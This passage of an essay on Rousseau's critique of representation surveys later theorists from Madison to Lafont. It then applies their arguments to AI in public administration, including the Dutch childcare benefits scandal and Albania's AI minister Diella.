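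Madison's examples count against Rousseau's belief that voters will be fair when they make a rule that also binds them. A law on private debts may apply to everyone, but creditors and debtors have opposing interests in it, and both vote. When the majority sets taxes, it saves every shilling that it shifts onto the minority. Madison concludes that much legislation amounts to a lawsuit between large groups who also act as its judges.

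Madison offers two remedies for faction: elected representatives and a large republic. Elections can "refine and enlarge the public views" by passing them through a body of wise and patriotic citizens. He admits that "the effect may be inverted", since schemers may win votes by intrigue and then betray the voters. He thinks this is less likely in a large republic, where there are more good candidates for each seat and a schemer must deceive or bribe more people. But he also warns that a representative with too many voters will know little about their local circumstances.

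Madison relies more on size itself. A larger country contains more interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing the rest, and would find it harder to organise if it did. Suppose that 40% of a population wants to cancel all debts, and that each community is a random sample of that population. A village of five will have a majority for cancellation about 32% of the time, and a town of 101 only about 2% of the time. But if 60% of the population wants to cancel debts, the town will almost certainly have a majority for it. Size therefore protects creditors only if it brings in enough other interests to keep supporters of cancellation below half.

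Madison's remedy does not depend on deputies, because a large people voting directly would be just as varied. His main argument therefore favours large states more than it favours parliaments. Deputies are also few and meet every day, and he expects people to plot together in those conditions. Rousseau himself wants no factions or, failing that, many of equal strength. But he also wants a small state, where Madison has good reason to think that one interest will often dominate.

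*Idee sur le mode de la sanction des Loix*, a French pamphlet from the time of the National Convention, which first met in 1792, applied Madison's point about judges and parties to deputies. It warned citizens that representatives who both make and sanction the laws "become judges in their own cause". Its author inferred from the lack of complaints that the citizens had submitted to this. By Rousseau's standard, their silence would count as consent only if they had a way to object.

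In *The Federalist 63* (March 1788), Madison defends a government in which the people have no direct vote. The essay is generally attributed to him, though Alexander Hamilton also claimed it. Madison finds representatives in the ancient republics too, including the Roman tribunes, whom Rousseau had praised for leaving lawmaking to the people. He writes that the American governments differ because the people, acting as a body, play no part in them at all, which he counts as a great advantage.

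Madison defends a senate because a people may briefly demand something it will soon regret. The Athenians, he says, decreed hemlock for a citizen one day and statues to him the next. A senate could delay such a measure until tempers cooled, and Madison expects the community's considered opinion to win in the end. He accepts that representatives may betray the people's interests, while the people "can never wilfully betray their own". He therefore wants two chambers, and points out that senators who hoped to become tyrants would have to corrupt the state legislatures, the other house and finally the voters. This need to corrupt several bodies partly answers Rousseau's complaint that the English court found a seven-year parliament worth buying.

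Rousseau could reply that the danger of haste is a reason to delay the people's decisions, not to exclude the people from making them, since they could vote on every law twice, a year apart. He could add that sentencing a man to drink hemlock is a decree, which he would not let the Sovereign pass. But a hasty general law can also do permanent damage, for example by driving out everyone of a certain religion. And since Rousseau holds that no fundamental law binds the people, an angry assembly could abolish the requirement for a second vote on the same day as the first.

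### Deputies the people can correct

Thomas Paine, the English-born writer who took part in the American and French revolutions, began closer to Rousseau. In *Common Sense* (1776) he imagined settlers making their first laws together under a tree, much as Rousseau had pictured free peasants settling affairs of state under an oak (IV.1). As Paine's colony grows, the settlers choose delegates who have the same concerns at stake and will act as the whole body would have acted. Frequent elections return the delegates to the ranks of ordinary citizens, so they have little to gain from a bad law. In *Rights of Man* (1791–92) he described this kind of government as representation grafted onto democracy.

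Paine therefore challenges Rousseau's claim that only chance could keep another person's will in agreement with the people's. He proposes to maintain that agreement by having delegates live under the laws they make and soon need their neighbours' votes. Rousseau's usual answer, that the settlers have still not decided anything themselves, is fair, but it is an objection of principle, and Paine can point to results.

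The Marquis de Condorcet wanted to give the citizens more than elections. He was the main author of a constitution that a committee presented to the Convention in February 1793. The title page of an English translation, *The new constitution of France* (Barrere, Brisot and colleagues, 1793), lists both Paine and Sieyès as members of that committee. In Condorcet's *Projet de constitution française*, a single chamber, elected every year, has the whole legislative power except over the constitution. But citizens also meet in local primary assemblies, from which they can force the chamber to think again:

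1. A citizen who wants to change a law or propose a new one collects fifty signatures in his district. His primary assembly must then meet, discuss the matter for a week and vote on whether it deserves consideration.
2. If the assembly votes yes, the other assemblies in the commune vote, and if they agree, so do all those in the department. The authorities may not refuse to call these meetings.
3. If the department agrees, the legislature must decide whether to take up the proposal. It prints how each member voted and sends the list to every department.
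4. If the assemblies of another department object to what the legislature then does, it must call a vote in every primary assembly in the Republic.
5. If the majority in that vote is against the legislature, the country elects a new one, and the members who voted for the disputed measure sit out a term. The new legislature must reopen the question within two weeks, and the citizens can challenge its answer in the same way.

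Condorcet also divides the legislature's acts much as Rousseau does. Laws are general and last indefinitely, while decrees concern particular cases or places, or need regular renewal. Both men class a declaration of war as a decree. This procedure lets citizens challenge laws but not ordinary administrative decrees.

Condorcet gives up the premise that a law is void until the people has ratified it. For him it is enough that the people can object. This fits what Rousseau says about silence in II.1, because the plan gives citizens a regular way to break their silence. It does not satisfy III.15, however, because the people never enacts or repeals anything itself. It can dismiss its lawmakers, but must obey the law it is challenging in the meantime. Rousseau can't easily insist on this difference, though, since he too treats silence as consent to old laws and never explains how millions of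 people could find time to ratify every new one.

The Convention did not adopt the plan but approved a different constitution in June 1793. That text, the *French Republic Constitution of 1793*, provides that the sovereign people "deliberates on laws". A bill became law if too few primary assemblies objected within forty days. The Convention then postponed the constitution until peace came, and governed through committees. The most powerful was the Committee of Public Safety. Robespierre, who had insisted in 1791 that nobody could delegate the people's power, sat on this committee and helped exercise that power without consulting the people.

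### Power that is too great for anyone

Benjamin Constant, a Swiss-born French politician and novelist, thought that the argument over who should hold sovereignty had distracted people from how much of it there should be. He published his *Principles of Politics* in 1815, during Napoleon's brief return to power. According to Liberty Fund's *Constant's Political Thought*, he also drafted a constitution for Napoleon in that period. In *On the Sovereignty of the People*, an English version of his 1815 treatment of the subject, he accepts as incontestable that the general will is supreme over any particular will, but denies that this supremacy extends to everything. He argues that part of each person's life lies outside any authority, and that a majority that invades it is as much a usurper as a despot is.

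Constant therefore rejects the total alienation in Rousseau's compact. Rousseau had said that someone who gives himself to all gives himself to nobody. Constant replies that the whole people cannot act directly and the Sovereign must use particular people to do anything, so those who gave themselves to all have in fact given themselves to whoever acts in everyone's name. He thinks Rousseau saw how frightening this power was, could find no one fit to hold it, and so declared that nobody could alienate, delegate or represent it. For Constant, this meant only that nobody could exercise it. A chapter heading in the longer version, *Principles of Politics Applicable to All Governments*, traces Rousseau's error to his wish to separate society's prerogatives from the government's.

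Rousseau would defend that separation, because those who act in the Sovereign's name only carry out its laws. But this defence holds only if the assembly keeps control of the government, and Rousseau himself expected every government to escape that control eventually. If the people's authority is unlimited, someone could then seize all of it.

Rousseau has a better reply to Constant's limits. Somebody has to decide where private life begins, and whoever makes the final decision looks very much like a sovereign. Constant relied on public opinion, backed by the division of powers, but both are part of politics. *Constant's liberal theory of popular sovereignty* (2021) goes further and argues that his protected sphere of rights rests on a liberal interpretation of the general will. If so, Constant needs citizens to will those limits together, and he is closer to Rousseau than he admits.

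In his 1819 Paris lecture on ancient and modern liberty, Constant also questioned whether liberty consists in making the laws. An ancient citizen decided on war and peace in the public square, but had almost no protection against the community's interference in his private life. Modern people mainly want to be left alone to speak, worship, work and trade. In a large country one person's share of sovereignty is too small to feel, and without slaves few citizens can spend whole days on politics. They therefore use representatives, as a rich man hires stewards.

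Rousseau and Constant both called deputies stewards, but only Constant let them bind their employer. He knew this was risky. A sensible rich man checks his stewards' work, he said, and people absorbed in private pleasures may give up their share in power too easily. He added that their rulers will gladly spare them every trouble except obeying and paying. Rousseau had given much the same warning about citizens who prefer ease to liberty. He could ask Constant what protects private freedoms once those citizens stop watching their deputies, and Constant could only urge them to keep watch.

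### "Forced to be free"

Two twentieth-century critics thought the general will was dangerous in itself, regardless of how much power it had. In *The Origins of Totalitarian Democracy* (1952), the historian Jacob Talmon argued that Rousseau treated the general will as a truth to be discovered, which let the Jacobins, Robespierre's party, claim to know it better than the people did. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin set out the reasoning behind such claims in his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). If a person has a true self that wants what is right, and his actual wishes are ignorant or selfish, then those who know better can force him to do what is right and say that he really wanted it. Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good is sometimes justified, but he objected to telling them that it was not coercion.

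Much of this overlooks what Rousseau wrote. The man whom the community forces to be free in I.7 wants to "enjoy the rights of citizenship without being ready to fulfil the duties". In the village with the well, he would vote for equal shares and drink the water but refuse to dig. When the others make him take his turn, they hold him to the same law as themselves and stop him from living off their labour. On this reading, "forced to be free" describes ordinary law enforcement. Rousseau can also say that his argument about sovereignty forbids a committee from claiming to know the general will without a vote.

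Talmon's charge is therefore strongest against the fact reading, on which the general will exists whether or not anyone votes for it. But reading I.7 as equal subjection to law does not remove Berlin's worry. In IV.2 Rousseau tells a citizen who honestly voted against a law, and is willing to obey it, that he was mistaken about his own will. Equality before the law also does not guarantee that the law is mild. In IV.8 Rousseau proposes a short civil creed, with banishment for anyone who does not believe it and death for anyone who publicly accepts it and then behaves as if he does not believe it. Such a law could come from all the citizens and apply to all of them, and still be the kind that Constant thought no people had a right to make.

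## Later theories of representation

Burke, Sieyès and Constant disagreed about what deputies should do, but none of them looked closely at what it is to represent someone. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin did so in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) by examining how people use the word. Its root meaning is to make present something that is not literally present. This looks like a contradiction, and Rousseau more or less treats it as one, since for him the people is either in the assembly or absent. Pitkin thinks we can resolve it by saying in what sense the absent person is present.

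### Acting for someone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* groups the uses of "representation" that Hanna Pitkin found into four views: formalistic, descriptive, symbolic and substantive. On the formalistic view, representation depends either on authorisation at the start, when people give someone the right to act for them, as in Hobbes, or on accountability at the end, so that a deputy represents the villagers because he will have to answer to them later. Neither idea includes a standard for what he should do in office. A deputy who ignored the village for seven years would still count as its representative, because the village authorised him at the start and would judge him at the end.

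On the descriptive view, an assembly represents a population by resembling it, as a map resembles a country. This is a standard only for who should sit in the assembly. On the symbolic view, a king or a flag represents a nation because people feel that it does. A dictator can produce the same feeling through good propaganda without doing anything for the people.

Pitkin therefore thinks that political representation must also be substantive, meaning that it is an activity. A representative acts in the interest of the people he represents and responds to them. She imagines going to a financial conference in place of a man called Jones, who is bad with figures. Jones would give up and probably make the wrong decision, and it cannot be her duty to do the same for him. She has to consider what he wants and what would be good for him.

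Pitkin thinks a representative must consider both people's wishes and their interests. One who followed only their wishes would be a messenger, while one who followed only their interests would never need to consult them. She finds the second tendency in Burke, who thought interests were objective and need not belong to anyone in particular. In her own account, the representative uses his judgment, but the people he acts for can also judge for themselves, so they may disagree. When they do, he owes them an explanation of why what they want would be bad for them. If he is constantly at odds with them and has no good explanation, he is not representing them.

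This is her alternative to Rousseau's claim that a will is "either the same, or other". Suppose the village deputy learns that the well is running dry and votes to charge for water by the bucket, which most villagers dislike. His will differs from theirs, but it is still answerable to theirs if he explains his reason, listens to their objections and drops the charge when the rain comes.

The people often have no will for a representative to match. Pitkin writes that a political representative acts for a group "most of whom seem incapable of forming an explicit will on political questions". An essay in Mises Wire, a libertarian publication, quotes this sentence to show that no ordinary kind of representation fits politics. Pitkin's answer to this problem is that political representation belongs to a whole set of institutions, which must stay ready to respond when people do form a wish.

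Rousseau's sentence still holds, however, as a claim about who decides, because Pitkin's deputy makes the decision. She shows that he can represent the villagers, but people can be well represented without governing themselves. She later came much closer to Rousseau on this point. Broersen (2019), in *Democracy beyond representation*, quotes her verdict that representative arrangements "have become a substitute for popular self-government, not its enactment". She thought this could be avoided if citizens also took part in local politics.

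### A government designed to differ from democracy

Bernard Manin, in *The principles of representative government*, argues that the founders of representative government designed it as an alternative to democracy. Madison and Sieyès both contrasted the two and thought representation better, not merely more convenient in a large country. Manin also points out that the founders ignored selection by lot, which the Athenians used to choose most of their officials. A lottery works just as well in a country of millions, and courts still use one to pick juries, yet he found no representative government that had ever used one to assign political power. Elections favour candidates whom voters find exceptional in some way, so citizens with an equal vote do not have an equal chance of office.

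Manin finds four principles in every representative government since the eighteenth century:

1. Citizens elect those who govern, at regular intervals.
2. Those who govern keep some independence from the voters' wishes.
3. Citizens may express political opinions without the government's control.
4. Public decisions have to go through debate.

Rousseau would attack the independence of representatives first, and Manin shows that the founders chose this independence deliberately. In August 1789 some members of the first United States Congress wanted the First Amendment to include a right to instruct representatives. Madison replied that freedom of speech, a free press and the right to petition already let the people communicate their wishes, and the proposal failed. The Paris Commune, the revolutionary city government of 1871, let voters recall its members at any time, but the practice ended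 with the Commune. Manin accepts that detailed instructions are unworkable when a government faces events nobody foresaw. Recall avoids this problem, so he infers that its opponents objected on principle.

Voters cannot make representatives keep their promises, but they can vote them out, and Manin thinks most of voters' influence comes from this threat. Suppose a government takes office with high unemployment and a large deficit. It raises taxes against voters' wishes because it expects this to lower interest rates and bring more investment and jobs by the next election. The government is still taking account of voters' opinions, but the ones it expects them to hold once they have seen the results. The threat works only if voters can tell who was responsible, which is hard under a coalition, and can remove those people from office. It works less well if those in office can use public resources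 to win re-election.

In Manin's account, it is enough that a majority of the assembly consents to each law after hearing the arguments, and the proposals do not have to come from the debate itself. He cites John Stuart Mill, who wanted a commission of experts to draft bills that Parliament could pass, reject or send back, but not amend.

Freedom of opinion distinguishes this system from Hobbes's, in which the people can speak only through their representative. Citizens who can march, petition and publish can contradict those who speak for them and find out how many others agree. Manin concludes that representatives can never say "We the people" with complete confidence.

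Manin does not regard representative government as indirect self-government, because the people judges what others have decided. In *Is representative democracy really democratic*, a joint interview with him and Urbinati by Landemore (2008), he called it a mixed form of government, in which elites rule but ordinary citizens hold them to account. So he accepts much of Rousseau's description of parliaments without calling it slavery. A people that can dismiss its rulers every few years has not promised simply to obey. In a footnote, Manin even treats regular elections as the mark of inalienable sovereignty, because the people hands over its right to govern only for a time. Rousseau would answer that a people cannot hand over its will even temporarily.

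In 1997, David Plotke rejected the choice between participation and representation. In his view, a citizen has political representation when someone she has authorised tries to achieve her political aims, discusses those aims with her and uses procedures they both accept. The opposite of representation is then exclusion, and the opposite of participation is abstention. This fits Rousseau's Geneva, where most men had neither a vote nor a deputy and would have gained from having either. It also fits a villager who argues with her deputy and campaigns against him, since she is both represented and participating. Rousseau would still call her excluded, because she has no share in the final decision on a law.

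### Will and judgment

In *Representative Democracy* (2006), Urbinati goes further than Manin or Plotke and argues that representation can be more democratic than direct voting on laws. She takes as her guide Paine's remark that "Athens, by representation, would have surpassed her own democracy".

Urbinati begins her case against Rousseau with the source of his idea of sovereignty. The sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin and the seventeenth-century English royalist Robert Filmer divided lawmaking between a king and his counsellors. The counsellors could discuss, advise and interpret, but only the king's will made law. He had to be present to enact it, whereas judges could apply existing law in his absence. Filmer wrote that when the king is in place, all delegated powers cease. Rousseau similarly writes that when the people has assembled, "the jurisdiction of the government wholly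 lapses" (III.14). According to Urbinati, he gave the people the king's part and kept the rest of the arrangement.

The people therefore exercises will, which amounts to accepting or rejecting a finished proposal. Magistrates and deputies exercise judgment, so they notice problems, draft laws and argue with one another. Citizens get their sense of unity from festivals and ceremonies instead of from argument. Urbinati adds in a note that the French king had more power than Rousseau's Sovereign because he could propose any law he liked.

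She also objects that a yes-or-no vote reduces many opinions to two. Suppose two of the five villagers rank a deep new well first, a cheap repair second and doing nothing third. Two others rank the repair first, the new well second and doing nothing third. The fifth ranks doing nothing first, the repair second and the new well third. If the magistrates ask only whether to dig the new well, it wins by four votes to one, although three of the five prefer the repair.

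Urbinati thinks representation can do better because it makes judgment public and continuous. Deputies have to argue where citizens can hear them, and citizens can answer between elections through the press, parties, petitions and protests. Parties connect each citizen's views with a view of the general interest. She takes from Condorcet the idea that people feel a decision is their own when they have all helped to prepare it, not merely because they all voted. *Debating representative democracy* (Invernizzi Accetti, Mulieri and colleagues, 2015) discusses her later book *Democracy Disfigured*, where she describes democracy as a double power of will and opinion. Voting and majority rule produce binding decisions, while public argument influences them, and neither should absorb the other.

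Rousseau's text partly supports her. He writes in IV.1 that in a healthy state the first man to propose a law "merely says what all have already felt", so he needs no eloquence to get it passed. The same chapter mentions the right to state views, make proposals and discuss them, which the government is "always most careful to leave solely to its members". Rousseau seems to be complaining, but he does not claim the right for all citizens. Urbinati notes that in the *Lettres écrites de la Montagne* he opposed popular initiative.

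But Rousseau does not separate will from judgment as sharply as she suggests. His voters have to judge whether a law conforms to the general will, and he says that in a well-ordered city "every man flies to the assemblies" (III.15), which suggests that they do more there than assent. The idea is also not wrong just because royalists had it first. Unlike Bodin's king, who stood above his subjects, Rousseau's citizens have to live under the laws they pass.

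Urbinati also compares representation accompanied by lively public debate with ratification that involves little more than a vote. But citizens could argue about a law for months through parties and newspapers and then vote on it themselves, as the Swiss do when enough of them demand a referendum. They could still only answer yes or no, but elections also fail to register some of what voters think, as Wolff's imaginary campaign showed.

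### Unequal influence

Urbinati recognises a danger in her own theory, which is that a government that depends on opinion gives extra power to those who can shape it, since citizens have equal votes but very unequal influence over opinion. She credits Rousseau's mistrust of representation with helping to reveal this danger. In the interview with Landemore, she named private money in campaigns and control of the media as threats to equal participation. Her example was Silvio Berlusconi, the Italian media owner who entered politics with his own party, and she called his rule a violation of representative democracy. Manin agreed that no leader may claim to embody the whole community, but he thought rival leaders still competed in established democracies.

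Ratification would not remove this inequality, because a media owner can influence a referendum as well as an election. But he would have to win over a majority on every law he wanted, whereas under representation he may need to win only one election or persuade a few hundred deputies.

*Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* argues that if politicians shape what their voters want, those wants cannot be an independent test of how well the politicians represent them. This weakens Pitkin's requirement of responsiveness, since a representative may be responding to wishes he created. It also poses a difficulty for Rousseau, whose voters can get their opinions from whoever drafts the laws. Broersen nevertheless thinks that Rousseau's critique stands until someone shows that people have no politically relevant interests before anyone represents them. But such interests are not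 enough to sustain the critique, because it is about the will, and people can have interests without having formed a will.

### Deference that citizens can withdraw

Cristina Lafont, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), asks when citizens may reasonably leave decisions to others. She accepts some deference, since nobody can study every question, but she objects to blind deference, in which citizens must accept whatever the decision-makers choose and have no effective way to contest or change it. She argues that a people that defers blindly no longer governs itself, even if the decisions are good.

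She directs this argument against both rule by experts and giving binding power to small assemblies of citizens chosen by lot. Supporters say these assemblies show what the whole people would think if it had the time and information. Suppose 500 randomly chosen citizens study pensions for several weekends and come to support a later retirement age, which most of the country opposes. They began as a fair sample of the public, but they have since changed their minds, as the exercise intended. A citizen who was not there cannot assume that they decided as she would. If their decision were binding, she would be obeying strangers whose arguments she has not heard and whom she cannot vote out. Urbinati raised a similar worry with Landemore, that elites might use these assemblies to legitimate policies while avoiding accountability at elections.

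Lafont also thinks that laws too far ahead of public opinion will achieve little, because they depend on the cooperation of people whom nobody has persuaded. In her view, anyone who wants better laws has to convince the people who will live under them, even though this takes longer. She would still let randomly chosen assemblies advise the public or challenge its opinions. She defends constitutional courts on similar grounds, because a single citizen who thinks a law violates her rights can use them to make the majority justify it.

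Lafont's condition resembles Rousseau's rule in II.1 that silence counts as consent only where the people is free to object. But Rousseau also wants the people's consent before a law takes effect, while Lafont can accept a decision that the people can correct afterwards. Correction is of little use once a government has felled an ancient forest, so Rousseau's demand for prior consent looks more reasonable for decisions that nobody can undo than for a water charge.

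None of these later writers requires the people to vote on every law. Between them, they require anyone who acts in the people's place, and would require an AI system that did so, to:

- hold a commission that the people gives and regularly renews, with no citizen excluded from giving it;
- act in the people's interest, and explain any decision that goes against their wishes;
- defend proposals in public debate before they become law;
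- leave citizens free to form and share opinions, and respond to those opinions between elections;
- remain open to correction, so that citizens can get decisions reversed and can dismiss whoever made them.

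## Sovereign and government, and what AI may administer

Rousseau requires the people to make their own laws, but he wants others to carry them out. An AI system that checks benefit claims or compares bids for a public contract seems to belong with the officials who do this work, and he doesn't object to them. But carrying out a law often involves choices that the law leaves open, and Rousseau expected officials to stretch their powers until they had taken over lawmaking.

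### Will and force

Rousseau explains government in III.1 by comparing it to walking. To walk somewhere, a person needs both the will to go and legs that can carry him. A State also needs a will and a force. The people supplies the will by making law, and the government supplies the force by carrying it out. Governing consists of issuing decrees, which the people cannot do as Sovereign.

Suppose the villagers vote that every household must spend two days a year cleaning the well. Somebody still has to draw up the rota, tell each household when its turn comes and deal with anyone who stays at home. Rousseau calls such a job "simply and solely a commission, an employment". The people may at any time limit, change or take back the power that goes with it, and an official has no right to bargain over the conditions (III.18).

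A government still needs some existence of its own, with councils, powers of decision and a shared interest in preserving itself, or its members could not act together. Rousseau admits that it is hard to allow this and still have a government that will always sacrifice itself for the people rather than the people for itself.

He uses a proportion to describe how strong a government should be. The Sovereign should stand to the government as the government stands to the people in its role as subject:

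$$\frac{S}{G}=\frac{G}{P}$$

Each subject is under the whole authority of the law, however many others there are, so Rousseau sets *P* at 1. *S* is the number of citizens who share in making the law. In a State of 10,000 citizens, *G* is therefore the square root of 10,000, or 100, and in a State of a million it is 1,000. As the State grows, each citizen's vote shrinks from a ten-thousandth of the total to a millionth, but he must obey as much as before. The laws match his wishes less closely, so the government needs more force to make him obey them.

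Rousseau warns readers not to take the square root literally, because moral quantities cannot be measured so accurately. But he does maintain that a stronger government has more opportunities to abuse its power, and that the Sovereign therefore needs more force to control it.

### Why the people should not govern itself

By 1762 Rousseau had turned against democracy in the narrow sense of a government in which most or all of the citizens are magistrates. The people might seem the best body to carry out its laws, since it knows best what it meant by them. Spector (2024) points out in *Rousseau's Case against Democracy* that Rousseau had earlier praised democracy, in his *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755), as the form of government closest to natural equality.

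Rousseau's main objection in III.4 to the people governing directly is that it would make them worse lawmakers. Villagers who spent Monday arguing about whose turn it was to clean the well would still have that quarrel in mind when they voted on the general rule on Tuesday. He thinks a government that abuses the laws is a lesser evil than a lawmaker corrupted by private interests, because a corrupt lawmaker leaves nobody to put things right. He also thinks democracy is impractical for anyone but "a people of gods." Citizens cannot stay assembled all the time, so they would set up committees, and the smaller committees would gain the most authority because they finish their business faster.

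Rousseau prefers an elected aristocracy, a small body of officials whom the citizens choose for their honesty, understanding and experience. In III.5 he calls it the best and most natural arrangement that "the wisest should govern the many", provided they are sure to govern for the people's benefit and not their own. He adds that there is no point in getting twenty thousand men to do what a hundred picked men can do better. By the same reasoning, if an AI system assessed claims more accurately than a hundred officials, that would be a good reason to employ it. The condition that it serve the people's benefit is harder to meet, and Rousseau does not rely on the virtue of officials to meet it.

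### Whether the Sovereign may sleep

The historian of political thought Richard Tuck, in *The Sleeping Sovereign* (2016), bases his account of modern democracy on the division between sovereignty and government. He starts from Rousseau's *Letters Written from the Mountain* (1764), which told the Genevans that they were neither Romans nor Spartans, and "not even Athenians". They were merchants and artisans who could not spend their lives on public business. But they could vote on their fundamental laws and leave the rest to a government.

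Tuck thinks this required two new ideas: the separation of sovereignty from government, which Rousseau took from Bodin, and the view that a citizen's main political act is voting rather than the discussion before it. Together they let millions of people who can never meet take part in legislation. Tuck argues that in most modern states the people ratify the constitution by a procedure such as a plebiscite, and elected assemblies make the less fundamental laws.

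*Plebiscites, Referendums, and Ballot Initiatives as Institutions of Popular Sovereignty* (McKay, 2023) describes an early attempt that went badly. In 1779, the towns of Massachusetts met to vote on a draft constitution, and each clause needed approval from two-thirds of the voters. Because the meetings could also consider amendments, they reported votes on different texts, and nobody could tell whether every clause had passed.

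Tuck takes the image of sleep from Hobbes. If a people elects a king for life but arranges to meet again when he dies, Hobbes thinks it keeps its sovereignty in the meantime, as a monarch keeps his while asleep. Hamel (2017), in *L'assemblée ou le plébiscite ?*, objects that a sleeping king can wake up and act at once, whereas for Hobbes a people exists only when it is assembled. A sleeper also notices nothing, so officials would be tempted to abuse their power, and the people would wake up knowing little about the questions it had to decide. Hamel adds that in the same *Letters* Rousseau defends the citizens' right to watch over the administration of the laws. A reviewer of Tuck's book in the London Review of Books asks how a dormant Sovereign can keep a will at all.

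Tuck could fairly answer that citizens may keep watch between votes without making laws, but people who keep watch are not asleep. McKay also cites Rousseau's rule in III.13 that the stronger the government, the more often the Sovereign should show itself. Robespierre at first accepted that the people might sleep, but he later changed his mind and told his audience to read Rousseau on the dangers.

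The dispute affects how much a people could entrust to AI. On Tuck's reading, the people vote only on fundamental law, so they could let an AI system write the rules for housing benefit as well as pay it out. On a stricter reading, those rules are themselves law, and the people must ratify them. The stricter reading better fits III.15, where Rousseau says "every law" needs ratification, but it would require the people of a modern state to ratify thousands of such rules.

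### Reviewing the commission

Rousseau's safeguard is an assembly held on a fixed date. It suspends the government while it meets, because "in the presence of the person represented, representatives no longer exist" (III.14). The assembly must open with two questions that nobody may suppress, and the citizens vote separately on whether to keep the present form of government and whether to leave it in the hands of the people now in charge (III.18).

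For a benefits office that used AI, the first question would be whether software should decide claims at all, and the second whether this system and its supplier should continue to do it. Asking the two separately would let citizens keep the arrangement but dismiss the supplier. But they need to be able to vote no in practice. If the office had let its caseworkers go and nobody else could read its records, a vote against the system would stop the payments, so most people would vote to keep it, whatever they thought of it. They would still have the right to take back the commission, but no practical way to use it.

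Who asks the question also matters. Napoleon Bonaparte held a plebiscite to get around the constitutional limit on his term as consul, and voters had to sign their names in a yes or no column. McKay notes that Bonaparte's supporters justified such votes with Rousseau's ideas. But Bonaparte chose the question and the date, whereas Rousseau's two questions come up whether or not the government wants them to.

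Rousseau did not think his safeguards would work forever. He argues that a government pushes constantly against the Sovereign and, with no third body to hold it back, must win sooner or later (III.10). A good constitution only delays this, as good health delays death. The government rarely needs a coup, since a ruler who seems only to be using his rights "finds it very easy to extend them" (III.18). Rousseau gives no date for this outcome, so his prediction is almost impossible to refute, and the fall of Sparta and Rome does not prove it. But regular review would make sense even if only some governments behaved like this.

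Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, describes a similar drift in offices that use algorithms. Officials with backlogs and tight budgets adopt a system because it looks objective. Its recommendation becomes the default and then the rule. The person who is supposed to check it rarely overrides it, partly because the institution discourages this and partly because he has forgotten how. Rousseau blamed usurpation on rulers' ambition, but in Sorota's account this drift can happen without anyone wanting more power.

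### A government with one member

In III.2 Rousseau writes that every magistrate has three wills. The magistrate wants his own advantage as an individual, the government's advantage as one of its members, and the common good as a citizen. A good State needs his will for the common good to be the strongest, but by nature his will for his own advantage is strongest.

Rousseau infers that a government becomes stronger as it becomes smaller. It has only the State's force to use, and whatever it uses on its own members it cannot use on the people. Business also moves faster with fewer people in charge. But a large body of magistrates has a will closer to the general will, whereas a single ruler's private will is also the government's will. One-man government is therefore the most active kind and the most partial. Rousseau compares a skilful monarch to Archimedes, who sat quietly on the shore and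 drew a great ship afloat (III.6).

Even a monarch like this needed tax collectors, judges and soldiers, who could delay his orders or refuse to carry them out. A single automated administration would need hardly any of them. It would use almost no force on its own members, and a new instruction could apply to every case in the country the same day. By Rousseau's reasoning, it would be the strongest government possible, and the people would have to review it more often than any other.

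It is less clear that such a system would also be the most partial. Rousseau says in III.2 that the private will would be at zero in a perfect act of legislation. If software has no interests of its own, a defender could argue that it comes closer to this than any official does. But whoever can change its instructions has interests, and would face no subordinates who might object. Its mistakes would also be harder to contain, because one system makes the same mistake in every similar case, while a hundred clerks make different mistakes, some of which cancel out.

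### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as childcare allowance fraudsters and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. Sorota puts the number at more than 20,000 families. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee reported in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the State had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month.

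Parliament's law on these allowances had no general exception for hardship. The tax authority read it as all or nothing, so a parent who could not document a small part of the costs might have to repay the allowance for the whole year. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019.

The authority also used a risk model to help choose which applications its staff would check. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model had used applicants' nationality (Dutch or non-Dutch) as an indicator, and ruled that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Staff could in principle disagree with a high score, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they were not told the reasons for it and so had little basis for disagreeing.

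Sorota uses the affair as an example of what automation can do, but according to the official findings, people were at least as much to blame. Officials used the model to help decide whom to examine. The repayments were ruinous because officials adopted the all-or-nothing reading and judges approved it. By Rousseau's standard, the nationality indicator and the all-or-nothing reading were both general rules that the people had never ratified, and only the indicator involved an algorithm.

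### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and the task of fighting corruption in the awarding of state contracts. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that the National Agency for Information Society had built Diella as a chatbot, with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

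Diella's legal position was weaker than the title of minister suggests. Many members of parliament objected that the constitution requires a minister to be a citizen and a human being, as the Dutch blog GeenStijl reports in *Albanië, van harte! Premier*. The president's decree on the new government made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. In Rousseau's terms, Rama held the commission and Diella was his tool for carrying it out. Rama and the officials under him were therefore responsible for its rules, and he could overrule it.

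A year later, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation for an alleged scheme to rig tenders. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays a story by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, says the investigation also covers collaboration with a criminal group. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls the minister a smokescreen for embezzlement. Rama continued to defend Diella. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he said at the United Nations in September 2026 that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

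The investigation does not prove wrongdoing, and it concerns the agency rather than any decision by the software. But it points to a weakness in the original plan, because the people who build the software, choose its criteria and write the tender documents can take bribes even though the software cannot. Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. If the agency was in charge, giving the software a minister's title only made the agency's role harder to see.

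### Rules that nobody voted for

Suppose a law gives poor families an allowance and requires officials to investigate doubtful claims. Out of 10,000 claims, 200 are false. An AI system gives each claim a risk score, and officials investigate every family whose claim scores above a threshold. With a high threshold, they investigate 300 families and catch 120 of the false claims. With a lower one, they investigate 1,000 families and catch 180. At the lower threshold, officials catch 60 more false claims but also investigate 640 more honest families.

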